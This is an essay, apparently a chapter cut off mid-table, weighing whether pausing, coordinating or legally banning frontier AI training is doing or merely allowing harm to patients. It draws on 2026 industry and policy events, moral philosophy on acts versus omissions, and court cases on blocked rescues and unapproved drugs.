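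Suppose a rival could finish the cancelled run's research in three months. If the developer stops and leaves the rival alone, the delay results in 2,500 expected deaths. If the developer stops for a year and uses its patents to keep the rival out, the delay results in 10,000. The extra 7,500 deaths come from blocking a willing helper, and the developer can't defend blocking the rival by saying that it only stopped its own work. Keeping its research secret is different, because the rival remains free to make the same discoveries itself. A developer worried about accidents would have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a dangerous model's design would defeat the purpose of the pause.

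### Rivals that agree to stop

A company that holds back while its competitors carry on puts itself at a disadvantage. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop training them. According to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*, he proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with him the same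 day.

Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of making an illegal agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they argue that it is illegal for rivals to agree to slow down together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Whether the companies made an agreement or only expressed similar opinions is therefore open to dispute.

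The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares the companies to four carmakers. Each might decide on its own to add a safety feature before building its next car, or all four might agree not to build faster cars for several years. The agreement would raise antitrust concerns because customers may get less for their money. Those concerns apply to any product, so they don't show that an agreement to slow AI would do harm to patients.

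An agreement not to help can give the victim a complaint that separate decisions not to help would not. Suppose two lifeguards are watching a swimmer in trouble. If each has already decided to stay on the beach, their agreeing to stay changes nothing. But suppose each is ready to go in, and one offers to stay if the other does, and the other accepts. The first lifeguard has then withheld his own help and also persuaded another rescuer to give up. The swimmer has a separate complaint about that persuasion, as the victim does against the enemy who bribes the surgeon to go home. Since each lifeguard made his promise in return for the other's, the swimmer can make this complaint against both.

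AI companies might be in a third position, in which each would rather slow down but carries on because the others do. An agreement to slow down would then look more like joint self-restraint, because each company would be getting what it wanted. The employees' statement is some evidence that companies feel this way, though employees don't decide company policy. But if competition would have pushed a reluctant company into finding the treatment, patients lose as much from the agreement as they would if the company had been eager.

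Whether a company can leave an agreement to pause also matters. Suppose two developers agree to stop for a year, and after three months one decides that its model is safe and wants to resume. If it can resume by giving notice, staying paused is still its own choice. If the other developer gets a court to enforce the agreement, it is blocking a willing helper for the last nine months, which account for 7,500 of the year's 10,000 expected deaths. The blocked company has a weak complaint because it signed the agreement, but the patients never agreed to the pause.

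Amodei suggested that the government grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought OpenAI could begin without one. Companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption would remove a legal obstacle to developers agreeing to stop work but would not itself make any of them stop, so the state would be closer to permitting self-restraint than to imposing a ban.

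### Suppliers

A chipmaker that refuses to sell to a developer withholds its own goods, even though the developer wants to carry on. Suppose someone hurrying to save five drowning people has no car and asks to rent a van, but the garage owner refuses. The refusal may be disgraceful, yet the owner has only declined to contribute to the rescue. So someone who stops a willing rescuer hasn't necessarily done harm.

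The answer changes if the supplier interferes with something the developer already owns. A chipmaker that remotely disables chips it has sold is like a garage owner who sells the driver a van and then lets down its tyres. A cloud company that ends a developer's access to rented computers is harder to classify, because it is withdrawing its own machines but may be breaking a contract the developer relied on.

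*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties pushed that month for stricter controls on AI chips. An export control stops a manufacturer that wants to sell, although to a developer abroad that can't get chips, it can look like a supplier's refusal. The government can't claim to be only withholding its own resources, because the chips belong to the manufacturer. Export controls therefore belong near the ban end of the scale, even though the government never orders the foreign developer to stop.

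### Companies that ask for a ban

Some companies hold back and also ask the state to restrain everyone else. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that he also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

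If Congress passed such a law at Anthropic's request, it would be helping Anthropic to restrain itself, like McMahan's doctor who disconnects a machine on behalf of its provider. But the law would also block rivals that wanted to continue, and Anthropic would have helped to bring that about.

Anthropic could reply that legislators make the law and are free to ignore its lobbying. That reduces its responsibility, especially if Congress would have passed the law anyway, but doesn't remove it, because a company that asks for a limit on its rivals foresees that they will have to obey it. So a company that lobbies for a ban needs to show that the ban is justified. It can defend its own pause by saying that it was free to stop its own work, but that doesn't justify lobbying to stop others.

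A company's motives may give us reason to doubt its arguments. The French AI company Mistral accused some established companies of seeking regulation that would favour them over competitors. But if the danger is real, a law may be justified even if the companies that asked for it hoped to gain from it.

Companies may also ask for rules that developers can follow without stopping work. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, partly by requiring developers to monitor their models during training. OpenAI already does this, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a rival could meet a similar requirement by spending more, OpenAI would share responsibility for the rival's extra costs and any delay, but not for a ban.

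### Conditions and bans

The EU gained stronger powers over AI developers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

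The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, while campaigners urged it to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A request for documents might delay a developer slightly, but it doesn't stop a willing developer from working. Removing a model from the market would stop the developer from offering it in Europe, though the developer could still train it and offer it elsewhere. If European patients already depended on that model, the Commission would be ending a service that someone else provided.

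When a state sets conditions, responsibility for a delay depends partly on how hard they are to meet. Suppose a state forbids the run in the invented example until the developer finishes three months of safety work. The condition leads to 2,500 expected deaths. If the developer could do the work but refuses, and the run stays idle for the whole year, the refusal leads to another 7,500 expected deaths. The state is still enforcing its rule during those extra nine months, but the developer could have avoided them by doing the work.

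This defence fails if the developer can't meet the condition. A state that allows training only when a developer can prove that nothing will go wrong has in effect banned training. A condition that only the largest companies can afford works like a ban on the others. If officials take two years to read an application that took three months to prepare, the state causes the extra delay, or at least could easily prevent it.

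Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September. On 3 December the White House announced that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that delays a model to comply with it is still restraining itself, unless it reasonably fears that the government will punish it in some other way.

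A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The pause would last until regulators had set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027.

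Under the bill, a developer could not end the pause by making its own model safe, because it would have to wait for regulators to write the rules. The pause would block willing developers more completely than the EU's conditions do. The ban on superintelligence would be stricter than the pause, since no amount of safety work would lift it. The prison terms make the bill more coercive towards executives, but patients have no further complaint if a large fine would have stopped the same work.

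### Whether it matters who stops the work

Barnett's remark that he would still be dead, however anyone described it, suggests an objection to the whole scale. A patient who dies because a company paused has lost as much as one who dies because a state banned the work. The scale also doesn't rank slowdowns by how many people die. More people die when a developer that nobody can replace pauses for a year than when a state bans the work for a year and a laboratory abroad largely makes up for it. Somebody who cared only about saving lives would then have more reason to prevent the company's pause than the state's ban.

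The objection is right about what patients lose, and a company that is the only source of a treatment may have more power over their lives than most governments. But patients would be asking the state only to leave the developer alone, while they would be asking the developer to keep working, pay for the computers and answer for any accident. If patients could demand this just because they would otherwise die, they could make the same demand of a scientist who wants to retire or an engineer who wants to change careers. Some consequentialists would accept that if it saved enough lives, though Barnett does not go so far.

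The reason for stopping can still matter more than whether a developer holds back or a state forbids the work. In the invented example, a two-week delay results in about 380 more expected deaths. A company that stopped the run for two weeks to save on electricity would behave much worse than a state that stopped it for two weeks to repair a fault likely to kill thousands.

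## Whether governments can rely on the distinction

A state that lets a developer continue seems only to allow whatever harm the developer's model does. This gives the state a defence that the developer lacks, and it explains why a state might have no right to stop a training run that the developer ought to cancel. The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, deny that governments have any such defence. They argue that a government is a special kind of moral agent, and that the distinction between acts and omissions fails for governments even if it matters for private people.

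### Two packages of policy

Suppose officials must choose between two policy packages for reducing murder. Package A includes prison, life sentences without parole and programmes to prevent reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If each execution deters 18 murders, as one study estimated, a state that chose Package B and executed ten murderers a year would prevent 180 murders annually.

Opponents of the death penalty may say that a state with Package B kills ten people, whereas a state with Package A merely fails to prevent 180 murders. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that choosing Package A, or just leaving it in place, is as much a decision as choosing Package B. Some policy on murder will always be in force, so a government can only choose which one. They imagine an absolute monarch who has defined homicide, fixed the limits of self-defence and set the prison terms. When her subjects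 kill each other, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. Her claim is absurd because she made the rules under which they decide whether to kill.

They also argue that the usual reasons for the distinction don't apply to officials. One reason is that a duty to help others restricts people's liberty far more than a duty not to harm them, but a citizen who asks a minister to prevent deaths at work is not taking away the minister's liberty. Another is that people who injure others tend to have worse characters than people who fail to help, but that difference has little bearing on whether a policy is right.

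The argument applies easily to AI. In the invented example, legislators choose between forbidding the run, with 10,000 expected deaths among patients, and leaving the developer alone, with 10,000 expected deaths from an accident. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, legislators cannot describe either choice as an omission.

### What became of the 18 murders

The figure of 18 came from a study by Hashem Dezhbakhsh and colleagues, who used data from 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Other studies put the number at 14 or 5. Joanna Shepherd found a deterrent effect in only six of the 27 states that had restored the death penalty, and in 13 of the others executions seemed to increase murders.

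John Donohue and Justin Wolfers later reanalysed the main studies of the death penalty and found that small changes in method could make the apparent deterrent effect disappear or reverse. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies could not show whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect on it. The committee advised against using them to make policy.

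Sunstein and Vermeule never vouched for the figure of 18 murders, and one of them was morally sceptical of the death penalty. They asked what would follow if the death penalty did deter murder, and accepted that their case for it would fail if it didn't. Their argument about governments doesn't depend on the figure, but if the argument is right, a great deal depends on estimates of this kind. The claim that a ten-year pause in AI would kill 680 million people has much less evidence behind it than the figure of 18 murders had.

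### Costly rights, officials and intentions

Sunstein and the political theorist Stephen Holmes had earlier challenged the related distinction between negative and positive rights. *The Cost of Rights* (1999) argues that all legal rights cost public money, including those that seem only to require the state to leave people alone. A homeowner's right to keep burglars out is worth little without police and courts. Similarly, a developer that asks the state to leave it alone still relies on the state to enforce its contracts and protect its computers. A government that leaves AI to the market has therefore already made many decisions about what developers and others may do.

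Governments are involved in almost everything, but that doesn't make negative and positive rights the same. A prison may have to spend money on training and supervision to stop its guards from beating prisoners. Each guard can still respect a prisoner's right not to be beaten by not hitting him. A prisoner's right to medical treatment is different, because somebody has to provide the treatment.

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private people, because private people have families and projects of their own, while officials act for the whole public and usually know only how a policy will affect people on average. On this view, an official who let a thousand people die to avoid doing harm herself would be putting her conscience ahead of her job. Sunstein and Vermeule adopt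 Goodin's approach, though they note that he says little about acts and omissions.

In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), David Enoch similarly argues that we have especially strong reasons to doubt that the distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it matters in itself when a state acts. It is hard to say what a legislature intends, since one member may vote for a ban because she fears an accident and another because he wants to protect a local company. If Enoch is right, legislators can't defend a ban by saying that they foresaw the patients' deaths but didn't intend them, and legislators who permit a dangerous model can't use that defence either.

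### Choosing a policy and doing harm

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State* (2014), Adam Hosein argues that the distinction can be applied to states. He replies to Sunstein and Vermeule that they attack the distinction between acts and omissions, when the one that matters is between doing and allowing harm. A person can allow harm by acting, as when a donor phones to stop a payment. So even if a government always acts, it may only allow some of the harms that follow. Similarly, a driver who saves five people and leaves one to drown chooses between two courses of action, but he doesn't kill the person he leaves.

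Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees that a government can't avoid acting and that this doesn't undermine the distinction between doing and allowing. He adds that the packages argument leads to conclusions we should reject. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and a later study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee thinks the argument implies that the federal government killed those people, and that a very low speed limit might be morally obligatory.

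Sunstein and Vermeule have a partial answer, because they accept that a state may build a highway knowing some workers will die, if the benefits are great enough. The same reasoning could justify allowing faster driving. But they would still have to say that road deaths are no different in kind from deaths the government inflicts itself, which is hard to believe.

Hosein's reply shows that states can use the distinction, but it doesn't show whether a ban on AI does harm or allows it. Legislatures sometimes only allow deaths, but it doesn't follow that a legislature that bans AI only allowed the patients' deaths. The legislature needs a theory such as Foot's or Woollard's to support that claim, and Quinn's theory would count against that claim.

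### When somebody else decides to do the harm

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that a government is never a bystander to murder, since its laws and punishments partly influence whether people decide to kill. Hosein replies that causally contributing to a harm doesn't make a government complicit when other agents intervene. If a council builds a footpath and a robber attacks someone on it, for example, the council has contributed to the robbery but hasn't taken part in it.

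This reply helps a permissive government more than it helps a regulator. If a state leaves a developer alone and the developer's model kills people, the developer's own decision to go ahead comes between the state and the deaths. If the state bans the run and patients die, no other agent has chosen to harm them, since the developer stopped only because the state threatened to punish it.

The reply also becomes weaker the more a government does for developers. Sunstein and Vermeule point out that when a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's home, it gives the factory a right to pollute. A legislature that protects developers from lawsuits over any deaths they cause similarly lets them impose that risk and takes away the victims' remedy, whereas one that has not yet considered AI has given developers no comparable right. If a protected developer's model then kills people,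 it is much harder for the state to say that the developer alone was responsible.

### The duty to protect

A state owes its citizens much more protection than a private bystander usually owes strangers. American courts rarely hold governments liable for failing to protect people from private violence, but Sunstein and Vermeule attribute this largely to the limits on what judges can enforce.

Lee thinks the duty to protect weakens the distinction between doing and allowing. In one of his variations on the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a prison camp offers to free Sophie's five children if she shoots Bruno, a prisoner who murdered her husband and escaped punishment. If she refuses, her children may die in the camp. Sophie would be killing Bruno but only allowing her children to die. Lee doubts that this difference settles what she should do, because she has a duty to protect her children.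 He accepts that the duty has limits, and that a father may not kill someone for their organs, even to save five of his own children.

Hosein answers that special duties to protect people also strengthen duties not to harm them. A mother has more reason to pull her own child out of a river than a stranger's child, but she also has more reason not to push her own child in. If a state's duties to its citizens work the same way, harming them could still be harder to justify than allowing them to be harmed, and by the same margin as without the special duties.

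Lee denies that a duty to protect someone gives you an additional reason not to kill them. If you owe a man money and steal from him, Lee argues, the theft breaks your duty not to steal but does not itself break your duty to repay him. But he accepts that a parent's killing of a child may be worse than a stranger's, because children are especially vulnerable to their parents. Citizens are also vulnerable to their governments, which control the police, the courts and the army, so this concession supports much of Hosein's argument.

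The disagreement affects the threshold for a ban. On the invented figures, the risk of an accident must exceed 1 in 2,000 before a state with no special duty to protect may impose a ban that does harm. If a duty to protect doubles the weight of the deaths the state allows, the threshold falls to 1 in 4,000. If it also doubles the weight of the deaths the state brings about, as Hosein suggests it might, the threshold returns to 1 in 2,000.

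### Limits on self-help

Governments also stop people from protecting themselves. They forbid citizens to own certain weapons, raise private armies or punish those who have wronged them. If a state takes away a shopkeeper's gun and a robber then kills him, it seems wrong for the state to say that it merely failed to save him, because it looks more like someone who blocked a rescue.

Hosein answers that such limits wrong no one if they are fair and make everyone safer. The shopkeeper might have survived the robbery if he'd had a gun, but he was safer every day because the people around him didn't have guns. If the law improved his chances overall and applied to everybody, he has no complaint about losing the gun, although he may have one about the police. The state can then say that it only allowed his death.

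A ban on AI also limits self-help. Without the ban, patients might pay a company to look for a treatment, raise money for research, or use a model themselves to search for existing drugs that could help. Whether the ban wrongs them therefore depends partly on whether it meets Hosein's condition.

Under the policy in the invented example, people without the disease avoid a tiny risk of dying in the accident, but the average patient's chance of surviving the year falls by one percentage point.

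A defender of the ban could instead judge it by each person's risk before anyone knew who would fall ill. The ban leads to 10,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people, so each person has a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying because of it, which equals their risk from the accident. Even by this test, the ban makes people safer only if the accident is more likely than 1 in 10,000. The patients can also object to the test, because they know they are ill and the ban takes away a chance they have now.

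The more people the accident would kill, the less likely it has to be for a ban to make the average patient safer. If it would kill 100 million people, as in the example, its probability would have to exceed 80%. If it would kill everyone on Earth, a little over 1% would be enough. People who want a ban because they fear human extinction can therefore meet Hosein's condition far more easily than people who fear a limited disaster.

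Another weakness of a national ban on training AI is that it leaves foreign laboratories free to continue. A law against private armies, by contrast, makes the shopkeeper safer because it also disarms the people who might attack him. If a foreign laboratory would do the same dangerous training run three months later, the ban only delays the accident, and patients still wait longer for a treatment. An international ban would do better because it would also apply to those laboratories.

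A ban must also be fair. Suppose a state banned companies from training advanced models but let its own military laboratories continue. Patients would give up a chance of treatment for the sake of safety while the state went on endangering everyone. A fairer ban might exempt models that are useful only for medicine, or the state might fund other research on the patients' disease. Some gun laws make a similar exception by licensing people who face a particular threat.

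A ban that fails Hosein's condition doesn't necessarily wrong the patients. The shopkeeper may not lay mines on the pavement outside his shop, even if they would make him safer, because they might kill passers-by, so a law against the mines doesn't wrong him. Similarly, patients have no complaint about losing a means of helping themselves if using it would wrongly endanger other people. If the danger is too small to make the run wrong, their complaint needs some other answer.

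### Punishment and regulation

In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Steiker (2005) accepts that governments have special moral duties, but denies that this makes failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing, while a state without the death penalty at most knows that more people will be murdered. Lee quotes her example of a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend. The mother can't excuse herself by calling her failure an omission, because she had a duty to act. But if the boyfriend kills the child, she has not committed intentional murder unless the child's death was her purpose.

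Steiker also argues that an execution is a punishment, and that punishments can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. Even if torturing torturers deterred torture, many people would reject it as a punishment. She mainly objects that Sunstein and Vermeule applied an idea about civil regulation to criminal justice, where it doesn't fit.

This reply doesn't help either side much in the dispute over AI. A ban on training is civil regulation, even if the state backs it with criminal penalties, and it doesn't punish the patients who die. A state that permits training doesn't want anyone to die in an accident, either. AI policy is therefore a better example for Sunstein and Vermeule than capital punishment, because neither banning nor permitting training has the features that make executions special.

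*Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the same reasoning would justify other injustices by states, and this objection does apply to AI. A government that cared only about the total number of deaths might force engineers to finish the treatment, or force healthy people into dangerous drug trials. Most of us think saving more lives is not enough to justify either. If so, we already believe that what a government does to people differs morally from what it fails to prevent.

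Lee offers a different account of what makes governments special. A state forbids people to punish wrongdoers themselves and takes over the task. It holds this power only on certain conditions, such as proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt and not punishing people more than they deserve. He compares the state to a summer camp that must look after a child but may not give him medicine without his father's permission, except in an emergency. The father may have good reasons to insist on being asked, even though he knows that waiting may sometimes be bad for the child. A camp that ignored the condition whenever it thought the child would benefit would misuse the authority the father gave it.

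Licensing AI also gives a state power on behalf of others, so similar conditions might apply. A legislature could require regulators to publish their evidence, let developers appeal and end a ban after a fixed period unless it votes to renew it. These conditions would sometimes lead to deaths, either by delaying a necessary ban or by ending one too soon. Lee's account explains why a state might have to keep them anyway, but not which conditions are right for AI. He thinks we have to work that out separately for each area of policy.

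His account also suggests why the distinction may still apply to states, though in a different form. Philosophers defend the distinction with two kinds of reason. Some concern the victim. Quinn, for example, argues that people need a say over what others do to their bodies. These reasons apply with particular force to governments, which have so much power over people's bodies. Other reasons concern the person who would have to help, who has her own life to lead. A government has no life of its own to lead, although the taxpayers who fund it do. A state therefore has strong reasons not to kill, but less excuse than a private person for letting people die.

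A ban on AI does nothing to the patients' bodies, so they can't easily appeal to the reasons for the distinction that concern victims. The people an accident would kill can appeal to those reasons against the developer, but less directly against a state that failed to stop it. Because a state has no life of its own to lead, it can't say that saving either group was too much to ask. So the number of lives at stake matters more in a state's decision than in a developer's, even if Hosein is right that states can use the distinction.

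### If the distinction fails for states

If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government has to defend its AI policy by the results, whether it restricts AI or permits it. It can't excuse deaths from regulatory delay on the grounds that disease killed the patients, or deaths from AI on the grounds that a developer killed the victims.

In the invented example, dropping the distinction between killing and letting die lowers the accident risk needed to justify a ban from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Critics who say that a ban kills patients therefore can't demand extra justification for killing if they also say that governments can't distinguish it from letting die.

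The argument doesn't change developers' obligations, because Sunstein and Vermeule don't question the distinction for private people. So some risks would still be large enough that a developer ought to cancel a training run, but too small to justify the state forbidding it.

The argument also applies well beyond AI. Sunstein and Vermeule accept that it might require governments to control guns more strictly, limit greenhouse gases or redistribute wealth to those who most need it. If a state is as responsible for deaths it fails to prevent as for deaths it causes, declining to fund a cure is as hard to justify as banning one that would save as many people. Opponents of AI regulation who also want low taxes and a small state would find this principle hard to accept, because it could require the state to tax AI companies heavily and spend the money on vaccines.

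## Legal precedents on blocked rescuers and withheld medicines

American and British judges generally don't hold people liable for failing to rescue a stranger, but may hold them liable for stopping someone else from doing so. The American Law Institute included this rule in its *Restatement of Torts* (1934), an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, and kept it in the second edition. Under section 326, anyone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving someone necessary aid is liable for the physical harm that results. Section 327 extends this to people who negligently prevent the aid, if they know or have reason to know that somebody is helping or ready to help.

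The rule can apply even to people who only refuse the use of their own property. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a customer from another bar asked a bartender to call the police, or let him call, because someone was threatening a man across the street. The bartender refused, and the man was shot dead. A California appeals court drew on the Restatement and allowed a claim against the bar's owner to proceed. McMahan's rule would probably count the refusal as letting the man die, since the telephone belonged to the bar.

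### A county policy on drowning

In August 1985, 12-year-old William Ross fell from a breakwater into Lake Michigan. A deputy sheriff soon arrived, and a few minutes later a lifeguard and a fire department lieutenant got ready to attempt a rescue. The deputy stopped them, and the boy died. County policy reserved water rescues for the fire department's divers and authorised civilians, according to the allegations in the district court's opinion, *Ross v. United States*.

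On appeal, the Seventh Circuit held in *Ross v. U.S.* (1990) that, if the allegations were true, the deputy had violated the boy's constitutional rights. The court distinguished failing to provide a rescue from using state power to stop one when no adequate alternative was available in time.

The county may have had a good reason for its policy, since untrained swimmers sometimes drown while trying to save others. But that reason hardly applies to a lifeguard, and the boy could not wait for the divers. A sensible general rule can therefore wrong somebody when officials allow no exceptions. Similarly, a state with good reason to ban most advanced training runs might still owe patients a quick way to apply for an exemption.

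### When a state only fails to protect

The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a boy whose father beat him repeatedly. County social workers received reports of the abuse, briefly placed Joshua in a hospital's custody and then returned him to his father. A caseworker visited the home and recorded suspicious injuries, but did little else. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

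The court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Constitution limits what a state may do to people but generally doesn't require it to protect them from each other. A state does have a duty to protect people it holds in prison or a mental hospital, because it has taken away their freedom to look after themselves. Rehnquist reasoned that the county had not created the danger to Joshua, and that returning him to his father left him no worse off than if it had never intervened.

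Justice William Brennan objected that Rehnquist had settled the outcome by taking the county's failure to act as his baseline. Brennan began instead with Wisconsin's decision to set up a child protection system and direct doctors, neighbours and the police to report abuse to it. Those people then relied on the county to act. Brennan thought a state is responsible for the harm if it "cuts off private sources of aid and then refuses aid itself".

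A ban on AI fits Brennan's description better than Wisconsin's conduct did, because it forbids the developer to help. If the run would have succeeded, the ban also leaves patients worse off than if the state had done nothing, which is the comparison Rehnquist used. But Rehnquist based the duty to protect on the state's restraint of the victim's own freedom, and a ban mainly restrains the developer, so his opinion gives patients little basis for a constitutional claim.

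### The police and the black ice

In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a case in which police officers removed one warning to drivers and interrupted another. Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car into a ditch. He had worked as a road gritter for ten years and saw that other drivers were in danger, so he waved at passing traffic to slow it down. The police put up a "police slow" sign while they cleared the debris, and an ambulance took Kendall to hospital. The police then removed their sign and left without treating the ice. About 20 minutes later, another driver skidded on it and hit Malcolm Tindall's car. Both drivers died.

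Tindall's widow sued the police and lost. When the police took down their own sign, they left the road as dangerous as they had found it, so other drivers were no worse off than if the police had never come. Under McMahan's rule too, the police only withdrew protection they had provided themselves.

Kendall's warnings were different, because he would have carried on if the police had not arrived. The judges accepted for the first time that someone can be liable in negligence for interfering with another person's rescue or warning. According to Thomson Reuters' *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), they also disapproved a judge's 1997 decision that the coastguard owed no duty of care when it misdirected other rescuers.

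The widow's claim still failed, because the police had no reason to know that Kendall had been warning traffic. He had told the emergency call handler about the ice but not about his warnings. The case note *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse* criticises the judgment for leaving two explanations open. Either the police made matters worse but weren't liable because they couldn't have known, or their ignorance meant they hadn't made matters worse at all. The note argues that whether the police made matters worse should be a separate question from whether they could have known. This seems right, since someone who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink still kills the person who drinks it, even if nobody should blame or sue them.

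The judges also endorsed a version of the principle under which someone who knowingly deters a helper must take reasonable steps to provide the help needed. By analogy, a state that knowingly bans a promising training run might owe the patients other research into their disease, rather than permission for the run to continue.

### Dying patients and unapproved drugs

The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, wanted access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of human trials. This phase usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough for further trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally forbade companies to sell drugs at that stage, although its programmes gave some patients early access. The Alliance argued that the Constitution protected a patient's attempt to save her own life, and relied partly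 on the rule against interfering with rescue.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for the majority that the rule protects only "necessary" aid, and that nobody had shown these drugs to be safe or effective. He cited evidence that only 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. The government therefore needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from drugs that might kill them met that standard.

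In her dissent, Judge Judith Rogers accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver speeding towards a cliff needs to brake, even though the car may not stop in time. She also pointed out that some members of the Alliance had died after being denied drugs that the FDA later approved.

Rogers is right that a patient can need something that may not work, but an experimental drug can also shorten the patient's life, whereas braking doesn't usually make a crash more likely. Griffith's opinion cites torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer withdrew from a trial of more than 15,000 patients in 2006 because patients taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo.

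Under Griffith's reasoning, the forbidden run would be too speculative to count as necessary aid. It could count under Rogers's reasoning if the patients had no other hope, though the state might still have a strong enough reason to stop it.

### The case against drug approval

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan makes a moral case for patients' access to drugs, most fully in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She starts from the principle of informed consent. If a diabetic may refuse insulin against her doctor's advice, even at the risk of her life, Flanigan thinks another diabetic should be free to take insulin against his doctor's advice. In both cases the patient bears the risk and is entitled to decide whether to accept it. Officials who stop a patient from buying a drug therefore wrong him, even if they are right that he shouldn't take it. On her view, an agency may test drugs and publish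 its findings but may not forbid adults to use those it rejects.

Griffith answered a similar argument from the Alliance by saying that the right to refuse treatment comes partly from the rule that forced medication is battery, and that a right to keep a drug out of your body doesn't imply a right to obtain one. Flanigan could reply that the patient only wants officials to leave a willing seller alone, just as the stranger waiting for bone marrow wants the employer to let the volunteer leave work.

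In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's delays in approving drugs, compared with approval in other countries, led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that its greater caution saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. On these figures the delays would be hard to defend even if they only allowed deaths, because the lowest estimate of deaths is more than twice the highest estimate of lives saved. Counting the delays as doing harm would strengthen the case against them.

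Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a later reform, under which drug companies paid fees that helped the FDA review drugs faster. In 2008 they estimated that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved under the reform and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

Both studies support faster reviews, but neither shows that the United States should let companies sell drugs without approval. Gieringer compared the FDA with foreign regulators that also assessed drugs, and the reform that Philipson and colleagues studied still required companies to complete trials. AI regulators could follow the reform's example by hiring more staff to examine models, which would shorten delays without lowering safety standards.

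### The defence of drug approval

Congress introduced the main drug approval rules after disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the following year Congress required companies to test new drugs for safety. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress also required evidence that drugs work.

Before large trials, nobody knows a drug's risks, so patients can't easily protect themselves by judging them. The FDA told the Alliance that the group's proposal gave "almost total weight to the goal of early availability" and too little to reasonable knowledge of a drug's effects. Patients may accept a known risk for themselves, but it is harder to say what risk they have accepted when even the manufacturer doesn't know whether its drug kills more people than it saves.

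Approval rules also help later patients by producing evidence. If people could buy an experimental drug, fewer of them might join a trial in which they could receive a placebo, and companies would have less reason to pay for trials. Later patients would then choose treatments with less information. Flanigan's appeal to consent doesn't fully answer this concern, because a patient who consents to the risks of an untested drug can't consent to the loss of evidence on behalf of later patients.

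This defence explains why a state might require trials, but it doesn't justify every delay. Once a trial has answered the important questions, making patients wait while an application sits unreviewed produces no further evidence.

### How closely AI regulation resembles these cases

The table compares the forbidden run with the three cases in which somebody stood between a person and possible help.

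| | The drowning boy | The black ice | Unapproved drugs | The forbidden run |
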